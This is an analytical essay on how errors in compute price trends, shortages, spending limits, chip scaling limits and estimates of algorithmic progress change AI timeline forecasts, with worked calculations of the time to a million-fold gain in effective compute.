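A wrong compute price has little effect on a timeline forecast while spending and algorithmic efficiency are growing quickly, but a large effect once they slow down. Suppose one forecaster expects price-performance to double every 1.7 years and another expects it to double every 4.1 years. If spending and algorithms together multiply effective compute by ten each year, their forecasts of when it will have grown a million-fold differ by six months. If spending and algorithms stay constant, the gap is almost 50 years. A price forecast can also fail for other reasons, such as a shortage that leaves buyers with money but no chips. Even so, algorithms have contributed more than cheaper hardware to recent progress, and estimates of their contribution are the larger source of error.

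### The time to a million-fold gain

A million-fold gain, or six orders of magnitude, is a round number for the test and not an estimate of what advanced AI requires. The faster price trend is Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025, and the slower one comes from the superforecasters' answers in 2022. If a is the factor by which spending and algorithms together raise effective compute each year, and d is the doubling time of price-performance in years, then

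years = 6 ÷ (log10(a) + log10(2)/d)

With a at 10 and d at 1.7, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 0.177, and the answer is 5.1 years.

| Yearly gain from spending and algorithms | Price-performance doubles every 1.7 years | Doubles every 4.1 years | Never improves again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 5.1 years | 5.6 years | 6.0 years |
| Threefold (flat spending) | 9.2 years | 10.9 years | 12.6 years |
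| None | 34 years | 82 years | Never |

The tenfold row is close to the recent pace. Epoch AI found that developers need about a sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability, and buyers spent about 1.6 times as much on accelerators in 2025 as in 2024. Together, these give a gain of nearly tenfold a year. At that pace, the million-fold gain would arrive less than a year late even if price-performance stopped improving entirely. The bottom row is an extreme case, because spending would have to stop growing and algorithms would have to stop improving.

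If compute starts out ten times as expensive as the forecaster thinks, the forecast is one order of magnitude short from the first day. On the faster price trend, making that up takes 10 months in the tenfold row, 18 months in the threefold row and nearly six years in the last row. A tenfold error in the starting price therefore matters more than using the wrong trend when progress is fast, about as much when spending is flat, and much less when only the price is improving.

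### Shortages

Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar assumes that a developer can buy as much compute as it likes at the quoted price, which isn't true in a shortage. If every developer doubles its budget while the number of chips stays the same, rents double and nobody gets more compute. A forecaster who kept using the old price would wrongly calculate that each developer's compute had doubled.

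Part of the shortage reaches users as limits, not prices. The industry analyst Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Scarcity doesn't explain all of this. Subscriptions have limits partly because a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

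Anthropic also buys more expensive short-term compute when demand outgrows its long-term capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on this in one quarter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts its total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If both figures cover the same quarter, about half the money went to short-term compute, and a single number for FLOP per dollar would be wrong for both kinds of compute.

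A timeline forecast can also be wrong when its compute price is right, because price doesn't account for lead times. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

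A leading developer can avoid some of this by taking compute from others. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A company that went from 12% to 48% would have four times as much compute without anyone making another chip. This one-time gain would save about six months in the tenfold row.

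For forecasts a few years ahead, it may be better to leave price out and estimate how much compute the world can physically supply. An earlier Epoch AI study did this for 2030 and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, with power the likeliest constraint and chip manufacturing the next. That is 2,000 times 10^26 FLOP, the scale that Grok-3 passed in early 2025. For effective compute to grow a million-fold from 10^26 FLOP, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 500. Over the four years to the end of 2030, that is 4.7-fold a year, below the sixfold rate above.

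### Limits on spending

Spending can't grow at its present rate for long. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion. By You's estimate, it is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic to about $2.6 trillion a year, more than twice what Deloitte expected the largest cloud companies together to invest in 2026.

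It is less clear when the limit will arrive. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. By October, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) was reporting growing fear and exasperation among the lenders behind the boom. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised about $81 billion, but its compute commitments come to roughly $895 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements either depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or allow one side to withdraw.

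Smaller cloud companies are under more strain. Patience notes that unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, yield around 15%. Expensive borrowing in turn raises the price of compute. A company that finances a $32,000 accelerator over four years pays about $9,200 a year at 6% interest and $11,200, or 21% more, at 15%.

A limit on spending makes the price trend matter more. Suppose the cost of the largest training run grows 3.3-fold a year for three years, from $1 billion to $37 billion, and then stays there while algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Effective compute grows a million-fold in 6.8 years on the faster price trend and in 8.0 years on the slower one. This gap of 1.3 years is more than double the six months in the tenfold row, and nearly all of the increase comes after spending stops growing.

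### The physical limits of silicon

Price-performance could also stop improving because transistors can't shrink forever. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) estimated when that limit would arrive, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all the progress in the data. If shrinking ends when transistors reach roughly the size of a silicon atom, as the paper assumes, GPUs of the present kind would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second with 32-bit numbers.

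That window has not yet begun, so we can't yet judge whether the projection is right. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released the same year, already performed about 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second, just under the bottom of the range. Since then accelerators have improved mainly in ways that a count of 32-bit operations doesn't measure, such as shorter number formats, more memory and packages that join two logic dies. TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips in volume, and imec's plans run to 2038, three years past the end of the window. But Hennessy (2026), in the January 2026 slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, shows that the time between nodes is lengthening and notes that the industry gave up its shared roadmap about ten years ago because the work had become too hard.

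The 2022 projection was meant to forecast performance per dollar, but prices proved too difficult to estimate, so it forecast speed instead. A chip that stops getting faster can still get cheaper, for example if Nvidia accepts a lower margin. In the last column of the table, where price-performance never improves, a one-time halving of the price would shorten the 6.0 years by about four months and the 12.6 years by about eight months.

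Some developers care more about speed than price. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* points out that if large AI companies are short of time rather than money, their training compute should grow with the peak speed of each chip and the number of chips. A limit on chip speed would be a problem for those companies even if chips kept getting cheaper, because they would have to connect more and more chips to finish a run on time.

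### Demand and AI as causes of cheaper compute

The table leaves out the link between spending and price that an experience curve implies. Suppose that spending stops growing but continues at the same yearly level. Cumulative capacity still rises, only more slowly each year, and

FLOP per dollar after t years = today's value × (1 + (1 − w) × g × t)^(w/(1 − w))

where w is the experience exponent and g is the growth rate of cumulative capacity, in natural logarithms, when spending levels off. With the illustrative values for accelerators (w of 0.44 and g of 0.916), a dollar buys 2.7 times as much after five years and 4.2 times as much after ten. A trend that doubles every 1.7 years gives a factor of 59 after ten.

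With algorithms improving threefold a year, the million-fold gain now takes 11.2 years instead of 9.2, slightly longer than on the slow price trend. In the bottom row the formula gives about 84 million years, or effectively never. The price trend matters most when spending is flat, which is also when an experience curve predicts the slowest fall in price. A forecaster who combines flat spending with the price trend of a boom is therefore likely to predict the gain too early.

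The same link works in the other direction if AI becomes useful enough to attract more spending, but the evidence for this is thin. In the compute forecast behind AI 2027, the stock of chips rises from 4 million to 100 million H100-equivalents while the total cost of owning one falls from $50,000 to $15,000. These figures imply a learning rate of 23%, but the forecasters extended a past trend in which chip efficiency improved 1.35-fold a year and did not derive the lower cost from the extra production. In the booms of 2023 and 2026, strong demand held compute prices up or raised them, so any savings from experience probably come later.

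AI could also make compute cheaper by helping engineers design chips and run factories. Davidson's takeoff model and *GATE* allow for this, but there is no good measurement of the size of the effect so far. AI's use in software research is easier to see. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

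Doubling the speed of hardware progress would save less time than doubling the speed of algorithmic progress. In the flat-spending case with the faster price trend, the million-fold gain takes 9.2 years. If AI doubled the speed of hardware progress, so that price-performance doubled every 10 months, it would take 7.2 years. If AI instead doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, it would take 5.3 years. Better algorithms also run on chips that companies already own, while better chip designs must first be manufactured. A new factory takes about two years to build, so a gain in chipmaking that arrived in 2027 would probably have little effect before 2029.

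### Cheaper results and cheaper operations

The cost of getting a given result from AI has fallen far faster than the cost of an operation. The two are related by

cost per result = operations needed × cost per operation

Experience curves for chips apply only to the second factor. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the whole product by tracking the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question. H100 rents rose during part of that period, so results became much cheaper while operations on that chip became more expensive.

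The 49% yearly gain in price-performance accounts for about a sixth of the 13-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from better algorithms and from sellers cutting their margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They combined benchmark scores with the lowest price that any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition keeps the prices of these models near the cost of the hardware. After they also removed the fall in hardware prices, about a threefold yearly fall remained, which they attribute to algorithms.

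The split is approximate. Few open-weight models had scores on the software benchmark, so the estimate is based on the science and mathematics tests. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, in which case investor subsidies account for part of the price decline. An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, so these figures are sensitive to the choice of test.

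The rate also depends on how new the capability is. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Gundlach and colleagues' data show that the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and reason at greater length. About half of the measured progress on the science test coincided with higher spending per question. The 13-fold figure is therefore a good guide to how soon an AI ability becomes cheap once it exists, but a poor guide to when it will first appear.

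A forecaster who entered 13 as the yearly gain from algorithms in a timeline model, with flat spending and the faster price trend, would get a million-fold gain in 4.6 years instead of 9.2. Using 13 this way would be a mistake because it already includes cheaper hardware, which the price term would count again, and because it describes the cost of running a model, not of training one.

### The contribution of training algorithms

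Estimates of algorithmic progress in training differ more than estimates of the price trend do. The older standard figure is threefold a year, while the *Rosetta Stone* comparison gives about sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold. That range tracks the models that match an existing level of ability with the least compute, so it describes how fast followers can catch up and may be a poor guide to progress at the frontier. With flat spending and the faster price trend, a million-fold gain takes 9.2 years at threefold, 6.3 at sixfold and 4.3 at sixteenfold. Choosing between threefold and sixfold moves the date by 2.9 years, while choosing between the two price trends at the threefold rate moves it by 1.7 years.

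Anthropic's account of its own models supports the same conclusion. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said on 4 December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). At the March 2026 contract price for an H100, and at half utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $130 million. That is about a third of one percent of Anthropic's annual spending on compute, though it leaves out experiments and failed runs. Doubling the price of compute would not have made such a run unaffordable. It would have had a much larger effect on serving customers and running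 experiments, which account for most of the remaining spending.

There are reasons not to generalise too far. A reply to backslashN pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he cannot see their data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. It plots the loss against time rather than compute, so outsiders cannot use it to separate the effect of algorithms from that of larger runs. McCandlish also stressed that compute remains an important foundation for AI research.

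A wrong compute price also distorts the algorithmic term, because some algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Each tenfold increase in compute then raises the technique's efficiency multiplier by 29%. If all algorithmic gains depended on scale this much, the gap between the two price trends in the flat-spending case would grow only from 1.7 to 1.8 years.
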